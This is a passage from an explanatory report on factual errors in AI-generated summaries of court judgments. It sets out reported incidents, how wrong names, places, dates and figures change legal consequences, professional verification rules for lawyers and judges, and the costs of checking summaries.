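| The attorney general's own announcement | It lists ten parties and never mentions Wolf River |
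| A local news report on the lawsuit | It names the companies and never mentions Wolf River |

The complaint describes the newspaper article differently from the last two pages, denying that the article reports a lawsuit against Wolf River but not that it mentions the company. The article probably does mention Wolf River, and Google's software may have combined a complaint about one solar company with a lawsuit against others.

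If so, a search of all four pages together would find "Wolf River", but a search of the attorney general's announcement alone would not.

Different searches also produced different errors, so correcting one answer would not necessarily correct the others. One answer described Wolf River as currently facing a lawsuit, while another dated the lawsuit to 2022. A third listed Wolf River among "solar lending companies", although the company does not lend money.

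Customers appear to have relied on these answers. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports Wolf River's allegation, not a court's finding, that former customers had cancelled contracts after reading on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit over deceptive sales.

### Invented citations and the trackers

Most public lists of AI errors in court cover filings in which lawyers, or people representing themselves, cite cases that do not exist. Looking up the citation usually exposes a made-up case, but only somebody who reads the judgment will find a mistake in the summary of a real case.

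The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of such incidents in the United Kingdom, and it reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classifies 64% of the entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. Some entries are confirmed, and others are only suspected or disputed. Lee warns that inclusion does not prove that anybody used AI, and that the percentages do not show which group makes more errors.

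Broughton (2026), in *Acting Judge Told to Explain Possible AI 'Hallucinations' in Judgment*, reports that in 2026 a South African appeal court found at least 11 false or inaccurate citations in an acting judge's decision about children's schooling. One cited case did not exist. In other instances, the decision gave the correct reference for a real case but misquoted the judgment. The appeal court upheld the result. Judge Ingrid Opperman suspected AI but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, and referred the matter to the body that disciplines lawyers.

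Trackers of AI incidents can also misdescribe court decisions. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that a tracker by the company Axis Intelligence still listed the case as an AI incident.

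The tracker's rules exclude cases where the court has not established the source of the error. The entry reported the lawyer's denial correctly but still named generative AI as the system involved. It is unclear whether a person or a program made that mistake. Checking the quotation's accuracy would not have caught it.

### Errors that nobody reports

Most of the people who noticed these errors had a particular reason to look. The dates of four incidents show roughly how long the errors went unnoticed.

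| Incident | Who noticed | Time before the error came up |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's claim about Walters | The journalist who had asked for the summary | Within 90 minutes |
| The Mississippi order | Lawyers for the state | 2 days |
| The New Jersey opinion | Defence lawyers | 22 days |
| The Amato errors in Deloitte's report | An academic and a journalist | Up to 54 days |

The lawyers knew their own cases and had an interest in finding mistakes. The Deloitte errors were found more by luck. Rudge became suspicious because the report cited a book he had never heard of and attributed it to a colleague. If the report had not cited that book, the false quotation might still be in it. The journalist's first questions to the department were all about academic works, and the department passed on the court errors five days later.

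A wrong date in the summary of an old contract dispute is likely to go unnoticed, because the people involved may never see the summary and other readers may have no reason to doubt the date. Reported incidents therefore probably over-represent shocking accusations against living people and recent, contested cases.

These incidents also don't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many correct summaries the same systems produced. If one in a thousand of the 950,000 or more AI summaries in CanLII contained a wrong name, about 950 would be faulty. None of the incidents involves a summary from CanLII, LawNet or the Romanian courts' system. Those summaries may be accurate, or nobody may have noticed or publicised their mistakes.

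A search of court decisions will miss some incidents. Opperman could not find a reported decision, in South Africa or most other countries, that found a judge had used AI in a ruling. Wingate and Neals had disclosed their staff's use of AI the year before, but in letters to the head of the federal courts' administrative office. Opperman's best-known example was Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge who volunteered that he had used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a judgment. He called the tool "jolly useful" and checked the summary it produced.

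A wrong number in a document from a known AI user can also be a human error. Wingate's letter about the faulty order correctly gives the case number as 3:25-cv-00417 at the start, then twice gives it as 21-cv-417. Nothing suggests that a model wrote the letter, and people often mistype numbers. Without drafts or a record of the software's output, an outsider often cannot tell whether AI or a person made the mistake.

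A legal publisher could get much better figures by having lawyers compare a random sample of its AI summaries with the judgments. This would give an error rate for that publisher's summaries. Checking how many of the errors had already prompted a complaint would give an idea of how many its readers miss or never report.

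## What a wrong name, place, date or figure changes in law

A wrong detail in a summary does not change the judgment. In the invented case, Mr Okafor still owes Mrs Marsh £42,000 even if a summary names the debtor as Mr Ellery, because anyone enforcing the debt needs the court's own order. The harm comes when people act on the summary, for example by missing a deadline or refusing to hire Mr Ellery. How much harm this can do depends on what the wrong detail determines in law.

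### Why headnotes carry no authority

The US Supreme Court settled the status of its own headnotes in a dispute about Arkansas timber. In 1902 the federal government sued to cancel its grants of 44 tracts of public land. Most of the buyers worked for a sawmill company and had agreed in advance to pass the timber to it. The Detroit Timber & Lumber Company had since bought the sawmill business without knowing about these agreements. The government relied on a paragraph in the headnote of an earlier decision, *Hawley v. Diller*, to argue that the decision settled the case in its favour.

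In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906, reproduced by FindLaw), the Court rejected the argument. Justice Brewer wrote that the headnote was the reporter's work, not the Court's, and misinterpreted the scope of *Hawley*. In *Hawley*, officials had cancelled the wrongful claim to the land before anyone received a grant based on it, so the decision could not establish what happens to such a grant. Brewer acknowledged that some states' laws gave headnotes a different status.

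Frank Wagner, a former reporter of decisions at the Court, explains in *How Not to Write a Syllabus* (2013) that the justices' chambers check each syllabus because of this case. The case is also the source of the note on every new syllabus warning that the syllabus is no part of the opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Explaining the First Citation in Every Supreme Court Slip Opinion* quotes the note in full. The staff summary of *Washington v. Ryan*, a decision of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, has almost the same warning. An AI summary that no court has approved can hardly have more authority than a syllabus or staff summary.

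A summary without authority can still influence the law. In 1886 the syllabus of *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* stated that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws. The opinion did not mention the question. According to Wagner, the Chief Justice had announced this before argument began and later confirmed the reporter's note of it, but left the reporter to decide whether to publish it. The statement added to the syllabus was therefore accurate. Decisions in 1889 and 1978 cited the case as authority for the rule, despite the opinion's silence.

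Wagner also recalls Justice Ginsburg's view that busy judges and lawyers often have time to read only the syllabus. If so, the warning at the top of the syllabus protects them only when something makes them suspicious enough to read the opinion itself.

### Names

A civil judgment normally binds only the parties. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), Greg Herrick had sued a US agency for the plans of a vintage aeroplane and lost. His friend Brent Taylor then sued for the same documents. Two lower courts held that Herrick's defeat bound Taylor. The Supreme Court disagreed because Taylor had not been a party to the first lawsuit, and sent the case back to find out whether he was acting as Herrick's agent. A summary of the first lawsuit that named Taylor instead of Herrick would make Taylor's later lawsuit look barred.

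In a summary of a criminal case, a wrong name can attribute a conviction to the wrong person. The magistrate who tried W.H. King, the Bombay tenant, also tried King's wife for helping him and acquitted her for lack of evidence. Changing "Mr King" to "Mrs King" in a summary adds only one letter, but it would attribute King's alleged offence to his wife, whom the court had cleared.

A party's identity can also change a deadline. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, imagine a person who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The usual period between private parties is 30 days, but it is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. If a summary named a private hospital instead of the department, a reader could give up on the appeal a month early.

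Getting a judge's or lawyer's name wrong rarely affects anyone's rights. "Chandrasekhar A. Lama" is a garbled version of Justice Aiyar's name, but the decision would have the same force whichever member of the court had written it.

### Places

If a summary placed Mr Okafor's Lowestoft workshop in Ipswich, the error would change nothing of legal importance, since English law applies in both towns. But placing it in Edinburgh would suggest that Scots law governed the sale.

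The UK Supreme Court had to choose between English and German law in *Cox v Ergo Versicherung* (2014). A driver in Germany had killed a British army officer, and the officer's widow sued the driver's German insurer. She could sue in England because she lived there, but German law determined which losses she could recover because the accident had happened in Germany. German law could reduce her damages if she gained a legal right to support from a new partner, whereas English law would have ignored that right. A summary that placed the accident in England would make a reduction look like a mistake.

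Whether a wrong nationality matters depends on the legal rule involved. Davinci's summary of the case about two Moroccan embassy workers described one of the women as Tunisian. Under the State Immunity Act 1978, an embassy's immunity could depend on whether the worker was a British national or a national of the embassy's own country. Those rules treat a Tunisian and a Moroccan the same way here, so the error is legally harmless. Calling the woman who sued Libya's embassy "Libyan" would have raised a different legal question.

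Lawyers can tell from the name of the court who has to follow its decision. Under article 141 of India's constitution, the law that its Supreme Court declares binds all other courts in the country. A ruling by a US district court binds no other court, and the same judge can depart from it in the next case. Legal-LED attributed Indian Supreme Court cases to American district courts, so even an otherwise perfect summary would have presented binding decisions as foreign ones that no Indian court has to follow.

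Taranukhin and Shwartz have a general way to describe this problem. They use "warrant" for the relation $W(c, a, k)$ between a claim $c$, a legal source $a$ and a context $k$, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the proceedings. A source warrants a claim only if all of these are true:

- it exists
- it supports the claim
- it applies in that context
- it is current on the relevant date
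- it has the legal status that the system gives it

One of their examples is a California trial court's order presented as controlling law in a British Columbia housing dispute. The order is real and may be on exactly the right topic, but it does not apply there.

Their paper is mainly about legal advice, and they accept that summaries may need less elaborate checks. But readers often learn from a summary which court decided a case and when. If the summary gets either wrong, a reader can quote the ruling accurately and still misjudge what it supports.

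### Dates

In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a prisoner lost the chance to appeal because a date was wrong by three days. Keith Bowles, who was serving 15 years to life for murder in Ohio, had missed the deadline to appeal against a federal court's refusal to review his conviction. On 10 February 2004 a judge reopened the period for appealing. The law allowed 14 days, until 24 February, but the judge's order gave Bowles until 27 February, and he filed on the 26th.

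The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Bowles was too late. Congress had set the limit by statute, so no court had the power to hear the appeal, even though a judge had caused the mistake. Dorf (2007), in *The Supreme Court's Most Kafkaesque Decision*, points out that Bowles lost his one chance to have a federal appeals court correct the errors he alleged. A person who relied on an AI summary instead of a judge's order would have an even weaker excuse.

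The majority opinion mentions a harsher example. Ryan Dickson, a prisoner sentenced to death, filed his petition asking the Supreme Court to hear his case one day late. The clerk refused it, and Dickson was executed in April 2007 without any justice having seen the petition.

Some deadlines are less strict. In *Hamer v. Neighborhood Housing Services of Chicago* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a time limit set only by a court rule, not by a statute, may not apply if the other side doesn't insist on it. In *Washington v. Ryan*, the Ninth Circuit allowed a prisoner's appeal to proceed by having the lower court enter its judgment again, which restarted the time limit for appealing. Five judges dissented, accusing the majority of ignoring *Bowles*.

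Justice Souter, who dissented in *Bowles*, thought it reasonable for a lawyer to trust a plausible date from a judge. He added that the case would have been different if the order had given the wrong year. Similarly, a lawyer reading a summary would probably question the 2019 date that Legal-LED gave for a case from the 1950s, but would have no reason to question a date that is wrong by three days or three weeks.

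A wrong year can still mislead a reader who accepts it, because the year determines which version of the law applied. King's offence was under a 1947 Bombay rent law that prohibited tenants from taking money to give up a tenancy. Maharashtra, the state that now includes Bombay, replaced that law with a 1999 Act that expressly permits such payments. A reader who believed Legal-LED's date would think that a court in 2019 had dealt with conduct that was no longer a crime.

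Procedural rules change too. According to *Part 52 Appeals* (2004), an earlier version of the English rules, a person who needed permission to appeal usually had 14 days to file. The period is now 21 days. The American rule that Bowles relied on used to require a request to reopen within 7 days of receiving notice of the judgment, and now allows 14. A summary that describes an old deadline correctly can therefore still mislead if it puts the decision in the wrong year.

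### An expired appeal period that looks open

Suppose a court gives judgment on 2 March 2026, but a summary dates it 23 March. A losing party reads the summary on 10 April and wants to know whether there is still time to appeal.

The table uses the American periods in the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026) and the English period in the Ministry of Justice's *Part 52*. It assumes that the American court entered the judgment in its records on the day it was given, and that no special time limit applies.

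| | US federal civil case, private parties | US federal civil case, government a party | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to appeal | 30 days | 60 days | 21 days |
| True last day | 1 April | 1 May | 23 March |
| Last day counted from the wrong date | 22 April | 22 May | 13 April |
| What the reader believes on 10 April | 12 days left | 42 days left | 3 days left |
| True position on 10 April | 9 days late | 21 days left | 18 days late |

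In two of the three situations, the appeal period has expired but looks open. In the third, the reader still has time to appeal, but three weeks less than they believe.

If the true date is $T$, the appeal period is $P$ days and the summary's date is $d$ days too late, an expired appeal looks open on every day $t$ for which

$$T + P < t \le T + P + d$$

This dangerous period lasts $d$ days, however long the appeal period is. If the date is too early, the reader may give up while there is still time to appeal.

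The American reader might still be able to appeal. Under Rule 4, a court can extend the time if the party asks within 30 days of the deadline and shows good cause or excusable neglect. For the private parties in the table, the last day to ask is 1 May. Someone who files the appeal on 20 April, believing it is two days early, and learns of the mistake on 5 May is too late to ask for an extension. English courts are more flexible and can extend the time even after it has expired, but the parties cannot agree an extension between themselves.

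A summary can copy the date on a judgment correctly and still give the wrong date for calculating an appeal deadline. The American appeal period starts when the court enters the judgment in its records, which may be later than the date on the document. In Bowles's case, the original judgment was dated 10 July 2003 but entered on 28 July. Some requests to the trial court, such as one for a new trial, also postpone the start. Anyone calculating a deadline therefore needs the date from the court's records.

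### Figures

The most obvious figure in a judgment is the amount somebody has to pay. In the invented case, a summary that leaves out the £23,500 hides a possible saving of £18,500. A summary that changes the deadline for returning the deposit from 30 April to 30 June could also make Mr Okafor miss that saving, because he might return the deposit in May and still face a demand for the full £42,000.

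Sometimes a sum also determines the punishment. Under the rent law in King's case, the fine could not be less than the amount the tenant had received. The magistrate imposed a fine of Rs 30,000. If the tenant had received Rs 29,500, that was the minimum fine, and changing the payment to Rs 26,500 would make the minimum look Rs 3,000 lower. The headnote printed with the judgment mentions imprisonment and a fine but not this rule, so its readers would not know that the sum mattered.

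Under US immigration law, a theft conviction is an "aggravated felony", and a ground for deportation, if the prison sentence is at least a year. A summary that changed an 11-month sentence to 12 months could make a person who is allowed to stay look deportable.

Section numbers are easy to get wrong, and a wrong one can change the meaning. The prosecution charged King under sections 18(1) and 19(2) of the rent law. Section 18 covered landlords who take improper payments, and section 19 covered tenants. The magistrate found that section 18(1) did not apply and convicted King under section 19(2). A summary that changed "19" to "18" would therefore describe an offence that King, as the tenant, had not committed.

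The number of judges on each side can also matter. If the US Supreme Court splits four to four, the lower court's decision stands but the case sets no precedent. Misreporting a five-to-four vote as four to four would therefore make the case appear to set no precedent, while misreporting it as six to three would make no legal difference.

In India, a Supreme Court decision binds later panels of the same size or smaller, so the mismatch in King's case matters somewhat. The website lists four judges and the law report lists five. A later panel of five could overrule a decision by four judges but would have to follow one by five.

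### Protection for fair and accurate reports

Someone who repeats a defamatory statement can normally be liable for it, as well as the person who first made it. Judgments often contain accusations, so reporting on them would be risky without an exception. In England, the Defamation Act 1996 gives complete protection to a fair and accurate report of public court proceedings published at about the same time. A report published later has weaker protection, which the publisher loses by acting with malice. AI summaries of old judgments would have to rely on this weaker protection.

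American rules vary by state. New York protects a "fair and true report" of a judicial proceeding, and many other states have a similar rule. Courts in both countries require only that the report be substantially accurate, so a wrong hearing date would not normally remove the protection.

A swapped name can remove the legal protection for accurate reports of court proceedings, because the summary then describes something that did not happen in them. A publisher may report that a court convicted the appellants of contempt, even if they insist that they are innocent. But ChatGPT's summary of that case named the appellants' four lawyers as the convicted appellants, which would not be an accurate report of anything the court did.

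A publisher can easily misread a judgment without AI, as *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976) shows. *Time* magazine reported that a Florida court had granted Russell Firestone a divorce because of his wife's "extreme cruelty and adultery". He had alleged both, but the court had not found that she committed adultery. A lawyer could have worked this out from her alimony award, because Florida law did not then allow alimony for an adulterous wife. A jury awarded her $100,000 against *Time*. The US Supreme Court refused to create a constitutional protection for inaccurate reports of court proceedings, but it set the jury's award aside because nobody had decided whether *Time* was at fault.

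A correct name can also defame the wrong person if the summary leaves out other details. In *Newstead v London Express Newspaper* (1940), a newspaper reported that Harold Newstead, a 30-year-old from Camberwell, London, had gone to prison for bigamy. This was true of a barman, but a hairdresser of the same name and about the same age, who also lived in Camberwell, sued. The Court of Appeal held that the story could defame the hairdresser even though it was true of the barman. The barman's occupation would be a minor detail in most summaries, but including it here could have distinguished the two men.

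A defendant who loses the protection can still win the lawsuit. The claimant must now show serious harm to their reputation in England, and must prove fault in the United States. Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, lost his case.

### Accuracy under EU data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply even if nobody's reputation suffers. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation responsible must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and must be able to show that it complies. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. The regulation protects living people but not companies, so it would cover a wrong surname for Mrs Marsh but not a wrong name for a sawmill business.

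Whether personal data is accurate depends on its purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers were personal data but that wrong answers did not make the data inaccurate, because the purpose of an exam is to record what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, a summary that repeats a judge's mistake about somebody's age is probably accurate as a record of the judgment, while one that introduces its own mistake is not. The Court has not ruled on summaries, but its reasoning fits the distinction between being faithful to the judgment and being factually correct.

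Courts in several European countries replace the parties' names with initials before publishing a judgment. If a model fills in the correct name from news reports, the summary reveals what the court chose to hide. Other parts of the GDPR may forbid that, especially in a criminal case, because article 10 restricts the use of data about convictions. The regulation also lets countries make exceptions for journalism, so whether the summary is lawful may depend on who publishes it and where.

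### Which errors matter

Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest treating a statement as "consequential" if changing it from true to false would plausibly change what a user does, or the user's view of a right, risk, deadline or remedy. For a precedent, one can also ask whether the error changes who won or what the case decided about the law.

The table applies these last two questions to three errors that Deroy and colleagues found in summaries of King's case.

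| Error in the summary | What the judgment states | Changes the outcome? | Changes the precedent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King was owed a balance of Rs 26,500 | He had demanded Rs 29,500 for the flat | No | No |
| The magistrate convicted King under section 387 of the Indian Penal Code | The conviction was under section 19(2) of the Bombay rent law | No | Yes |
| A judge entered a final judgment against King | The Supreme Court set aside his conviction | Yes | Yes |

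The wrong sum is harmless to a lawyer who wants to know what the case decided. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because of the meaning of one word, and its reasoning would be the same for any amount. But the mistake would matter in a sentence about the final order, because the Court left in place the magistrate's instructions on what to do with the Rs 29,500 that the police had supplied.

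The wrong section does not change who won, but it hides what the case is about. As Aiyar explained, King had transferred his tenancy to somebody else, whereas the law punished only "relinquishment", which means giving the tenancy back to the landlord. That reasoning has no bearing on section 387, the extortion offence. The wrong section also makes the accusation against King look much worse, since section 387 carries a maximum prison sentence of seven years instead of six months.

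The third error reverses the result and the precedent, since a reader would conclude that transferring a tenancy for money counted as relinquishing it.

Whether an error is harmless also depends on the reader. The wrong sum would mislead a historian studying what people paid for flats in Bombay in 1948. Taranukhin and Shwartz judge each statement according to who is likely to use it, and weight errors differently. Mistakes about deadlines, custody or criminal liability count as high risk, while background statements unlikely to change what anyone does count as low risk. They have tried their labels only on 18 short answers they wrote themselves, so it is unknown how well the method works on real summaries.

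NEPrec and NumPrec make no such distinction, and neither score would reveal that the sentence about the final judgment names the wrong winner.

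## Who must check a summary, and whether any error is tolerable

Professional rules in several countries make the person who uses an AI summary responsible for its errors. The rules are less clear about how much of the summary that person must check.

### Rules for lawyers

The American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. According to the opinion, a lawyer who relies on a model's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may breach the duty to represent clients competently. How much review is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. Before submitting anything to a court, a lawyer must check the output, including the citations, and correct misstatements of law or fact. The opinion is only advice on the association's model rules, and each state decides what binds its lawyers.

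In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of long contracts need not read them all, provided the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the originals and found them accurate. A lawyer could test a tool on judgments in the same way, but a small test reveals little about rare errors. If a tool makes a mistake in 1% of its summaries, a test of 100 has a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong. A lawyer would need about 300 faultless summaries to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%.

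In England, the High Court set out lawyers' duties in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which the First-tier Tribunal quoted at length in *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026). Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or addressing a court. They have the same duty when they rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible when they rely on a trainee's work.

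The High Court's examples of authoritative sources include the National Archives' database of judgments, the official law reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Some legal databases, such as LawNet and CanLII, now also contain AI summaries, so a lawyer who looks up a case in one of them still has to open the judgment.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, considered further rules in a final report in October 2026. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, the Council recommended that witnesses declare that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. It did not recommend that lawyers have a general duty to declare AI use in their written arguments. Lawyers would remain responsible for the accuracy of those documents under their existing professional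 duties.

People without a lawyer are also responsible for what they submit to a court. ICAS's *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI* describes a tax case in which a taxpayer used AI to help prepare his submissions and cited cases that did not exist. ICAS considers the High Court's guidance equally relevant to tribunals.

### Rules for judges

The current guidance for judges in England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025), lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task but warns judges to make sure the summary is accurate. They must check any information from an AI tool before relying on it, and they are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) interprets this as a duty to verify all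 AI output against primary sources. On that reading, a judge must check an AI summary of a judgment against the judgment itself.

The guidance also states that judges "must always read the underlying documents." If this covers every document, a summary cannot save a judge any reading, though it can still help the judge write the decision. The next sentence in the guidance is about evidence, so the rule may cover the papers in the case rather than earlier judgments that the lawyers cite.

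In August 2025, Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal used AI to help write his decision in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*. Taxpayers in a dispute over about £15m wanted HMRC, the UK tax authority, to disclose more documents. McNall decided the application without a hearing, mainly from five written submissions, and used AI mostly to summarise the documents before him. He treated the summaries "only as a first-draft", satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with AI. He considered the case suitable for using AI because he did not have to hear evidence or decide whether anyone was honest.

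McNall was not obliged to disclose any of this, but the decision does not record how he checked the summaries or whether he found mistakes, so it is not evidence of how accurate they were. The summarised documents were also the parties' arguments, not judgments.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, confirms that the 2025 guidance is still the latest version. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve any AI-generated material used in judicial work. The judiciary has piloted AI for summarising and other tasks, partly to find out how much human checking the output needs, but the article does not report the results. Approved tools must have no web access, so judges must supply the text themselves. ChatGPT made its false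 claim about the radio host Mark Walters after a user gave it only a link.

In 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, issued a practice note requiring anyone who used generative AI to prepare written submissions to verify that every citation existed, was accurate and was relevant. They could not leave this checking entirely to another AI tool. Trinidad and Tobago's rules on generative AI in court proceedings took effect on 8 July 2026, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *CJ lays out AI rules for Judiciary* (2026).

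### Three summaries that nobody checked properly

Gary Elden was appealing against decisions about his tax. He and his accountants had repeatedly missed deadlines, so HMRC asked the tribunal to strike out the appeal (end it without a full hearing). The accountants submitted a written argument that summarised five earlier cases in his favour. Four days later, HMRC questioned its accuracy.

Judge Allatt compared three of the summaries with the decisions.

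| Case | The accountants' summary | What the case was about |
|---|---|---|
| *Hok* | HMRC had applied to strike out an appeal, and the tribunal urged caution | Penalties for sending in payroll tax returns late |
| *Atlantic Electronics* | Delay alone is not enough to strike out an appeal | Whether HMRC could use evidence from two more witnesses |
| *Leeds City Council* | A tribunal must weigh a missed deadline against denying somebody a full hearing | HMRC's late application for legal costs |

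All three cases are real. The only wrong name, date or figure that Allatt noted was the year of *Hok*, which the accountants gave as 2011 instead of 2012. Someone who checked only names, dates and figures would have corrected the year but left all three summaries misleading.

Allatt found that AI had produced the summaries and that nobody had checked them carefully enough, which amounted to "professional incompetence". The accountants at first neither confirmed nor denied using AI. Even after Allatt sent them a draft decision explaining the errors, they defended the summaries as accurate. They later blamed last-minute editing that had put text under the wrong case names, and withdrew their text on *Hok* and *Atlantic Electronics*. Allatt did not find this explanation fully coherent, because the case they said they had meant to cite did not involve HMRC.

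The appeal survived, but Allatt ordered that the next written argument come with the full judgment of every case it mentions.

Allatt read all of *Atlantic Electronics* and *Leeds City Council*, 20 pages in total. *Hok* should have been easier to check, because the keywords listed on its first page show that the case is about penalties.

### The argument against relying on an unchecked summary

The argument has four premises:

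1. Legal readers act on names, dates and figures.
2. A wrong detail usually looks like a right one.
3. Only the judgment, or another official record, reveals the mistake.
4. The person who relies on the summary answers for it.

The conclusion is that nobody may rely on an unchecked summary for such details.

The first premise is true of an appeal deadline but not of every hearing date, so the conclusion should cover only the details a reader intends to use. The second has exceptions, such as the "Southern District of Madras". The third is sound because even a program that finds the mistake must compare the summary with the judgment.

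The fourth premise does not quite lead to the conclusion. A gambler is responsible for a lost bet, but that does not make betting wrong. The argument also needs the premise that people who answer to a client or a court must have good grounds for a detail before they use it. Professional rules impose that duty on lawyers and judges. A tenant who reads a summary of a housing case out of curiosity has no such duty, although relying on it in a dispute with a landlord would be unwise.

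With this premise added, the argument depends on what counts as good grounds. The American Bar Association's example suggests that a successful test of the tool can provide such grounds, at least for contracts. Anyone who accepts this could rely on a sufficiently accurate model without checking each summary.

### Headnotes and judgments contain mistakes too

Lawyers use human-written headnotes every day, but headnotes sometimes contain errors, so lawyers must check them against the judgment, as they must with AI summaries. In *Detroit Timber*, the US government relied on a headnote that the Supreme Court said misinterpreted an earlier decision.

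Readers have better grounds for trusting a good headnote than an unchecked AI summary, because someone with legal training read the judgment to write the headnote and a publisher put its name to it. The important difference is whether a competent person has compared the summary with the judgment, so an AI summary that a lawyer had checked would deserve similar trust.

Judgments contain slips too. The decision in Elden's case points out a wrong year for *Hok* but dates the tribunal's procedural rules to 2020. The rules are from 2009, the year McNall's decision gives.

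In England and Wales, rule 40.12 of the Civil Procedure Rules lets a court correct an accidental slip or omission in a judgment at any time, and rule 60(a) of the US federal civil rules is similar. It can be reasonable to demand more accuracy of a summary than of the judgment, even though only the judgment is binding. The two sides in a case know it well and have a reason to report mistakes in the judgment, which the court can then correct, but an AI summary of an old case may have no reader who would notice a mistake.

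A publisher could copy part of this system by letting readers report errors, checking each reported detail against the judgment and dating every correction. That would help later readers, but not someone who had already missed a deadline because of an error.

### Deciding which judgments to read

Readers can accept more errors in summaries they use only to decide which judgments to open. If a mistake leads them to open an irrelevant judgment, they lose a few minutes and find the error by reading the judgment. But they may never discover a mistake that leads them to skip a relevant one.

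Suppose a search returns 100 summaries, five of them about useful cases, and 2% of the summaries have an error serious enough to hide a useful case. The expected loss is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 cases per search, or on average one useful case in every ten searches. That loss may be acceptable for background reading. A lawyer who needs to find every decision against a client should open any judgment from the right court on the right subject, whatever outcome the summary gives.

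### The time it takes to check

A summary saves time only if checking it is quicker than reading the judgment, and that depends mostly on how long the judgment is.

Suppose a summary contains 30 names, dates and figures. ChatGPT's summaries averaged 16.5 names, and the number of dates and figures is a guess. Finding each detail in the judgment and reading the sentence around it might take half a minute, or 15 minutes in total. The table is based on an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute and the average lengths that Deroy and colleagues report for the test judgments and human-written summaries.

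| | Indian judgment | UK judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of judgment | 4,783 words | 14,476 words |
| Time to read the judgment | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Time to read the summary | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time to check 30 details | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time saved by using the summary | 1 minute | 40 minutes |

More generally, suppose a judgment has $J$ words and its summary has $S$ words and $n$ details. If someone reads $v$ words a minute and checks each detail in $t$ minutes, the checked summary saves time when

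$$J > S + v \, n \, t$$

With the Indian figures, the right-hand side is 932 + 240 × 30 × 0.5, or about 4,500 words, so the objection holds only for judgments shorter than that. Many people read legal prose more slowly than 240 words a minute, which would make the checked summary more worthwhile.

Readers can also check only the details they plan to use. Checking three would take a minute and a half. Links to numbered paragraphs could cut the time per detail to perhaps ten seconds, so checking all 30 would take five minutes.

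This check would find unsupported details and most misplaced ones, because the reader sees the sentence around each match. It would miss the omission of a condition stated in another paragraph, such as a discount for early payment. It would also miss errors that involve no name or number, such as "allowed" instead of "dismissed", or a false account of the court's reasoning like those in Elden's case. Reading the court's order as well should take a minute or two and would usually reveal a misreported outcome.

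A publisher can check a summary once for all its readers. Checking LawNet's 15,454 AI summaries at 15 minutes each would take about 3,900 hours, or two to three people working for a year. At the $20 an hour that Heddaya and colleagues paid their law students, this would cost about $77,000. At the same rates, checking CanLII's more than 950,000 summaries would take around 150 people working for a year and cost about $4.8 million.

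LawNet could therefore probably check every summary, while CanLII might have to focus on the most-read cases and check only a sample of the rest. Lawyers would still have to verify what they cite, but they would start from a more reliable text.

### Better models and the value of a check

Current models probably make fewer mistakes than those of 2023, so it may become reasonable to skip some checks. A check is worthwhile if

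$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the detail is wrong, $L$ is the loss if somebody acts on the mistake, and $c$ is the cost of checking.

Suppose Mr Okafor has a one-in-four chance of overturning the order to pay £42,000 in a further appeal, and a wrong judgment date would make him miss the deadline. Missing it would cost him £10,500 on average. Checking the date takes a lawyer half a minute, which costs £1.67 at £200 an hour, so the check is worthwhile if the model gets more than about one date in 6,300 wrong. Checking a date that nothing depends on wastes money, however often the model makes mistakes.

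Tolerance for errors therefore depends on what the reader does with the summary.

| Use | What to check | Errors that matter less |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing judgments to open | Nothing, unless the search must be complete | Most errors that don't hide a relevant case |
| Citing a case to a court | Every detail cited, and the passages that support the point | Details the lawyer does not use |
| Working out an appeal deadline | The date in the court's records and the identity of the parties | Sums, and dates that do not affect the deadline |
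| Publishing an account of a conviction | The name and role of everyone mentioned, the offence and the outcome | A hearing date that is a day out |

As models improve, more details will be safe to leave unchecked. Deadlines, debts and the names of convicted people will probably be among the last, because checking them takes so little effort compared with the harm an error could do.

### How well readers catch mistakes

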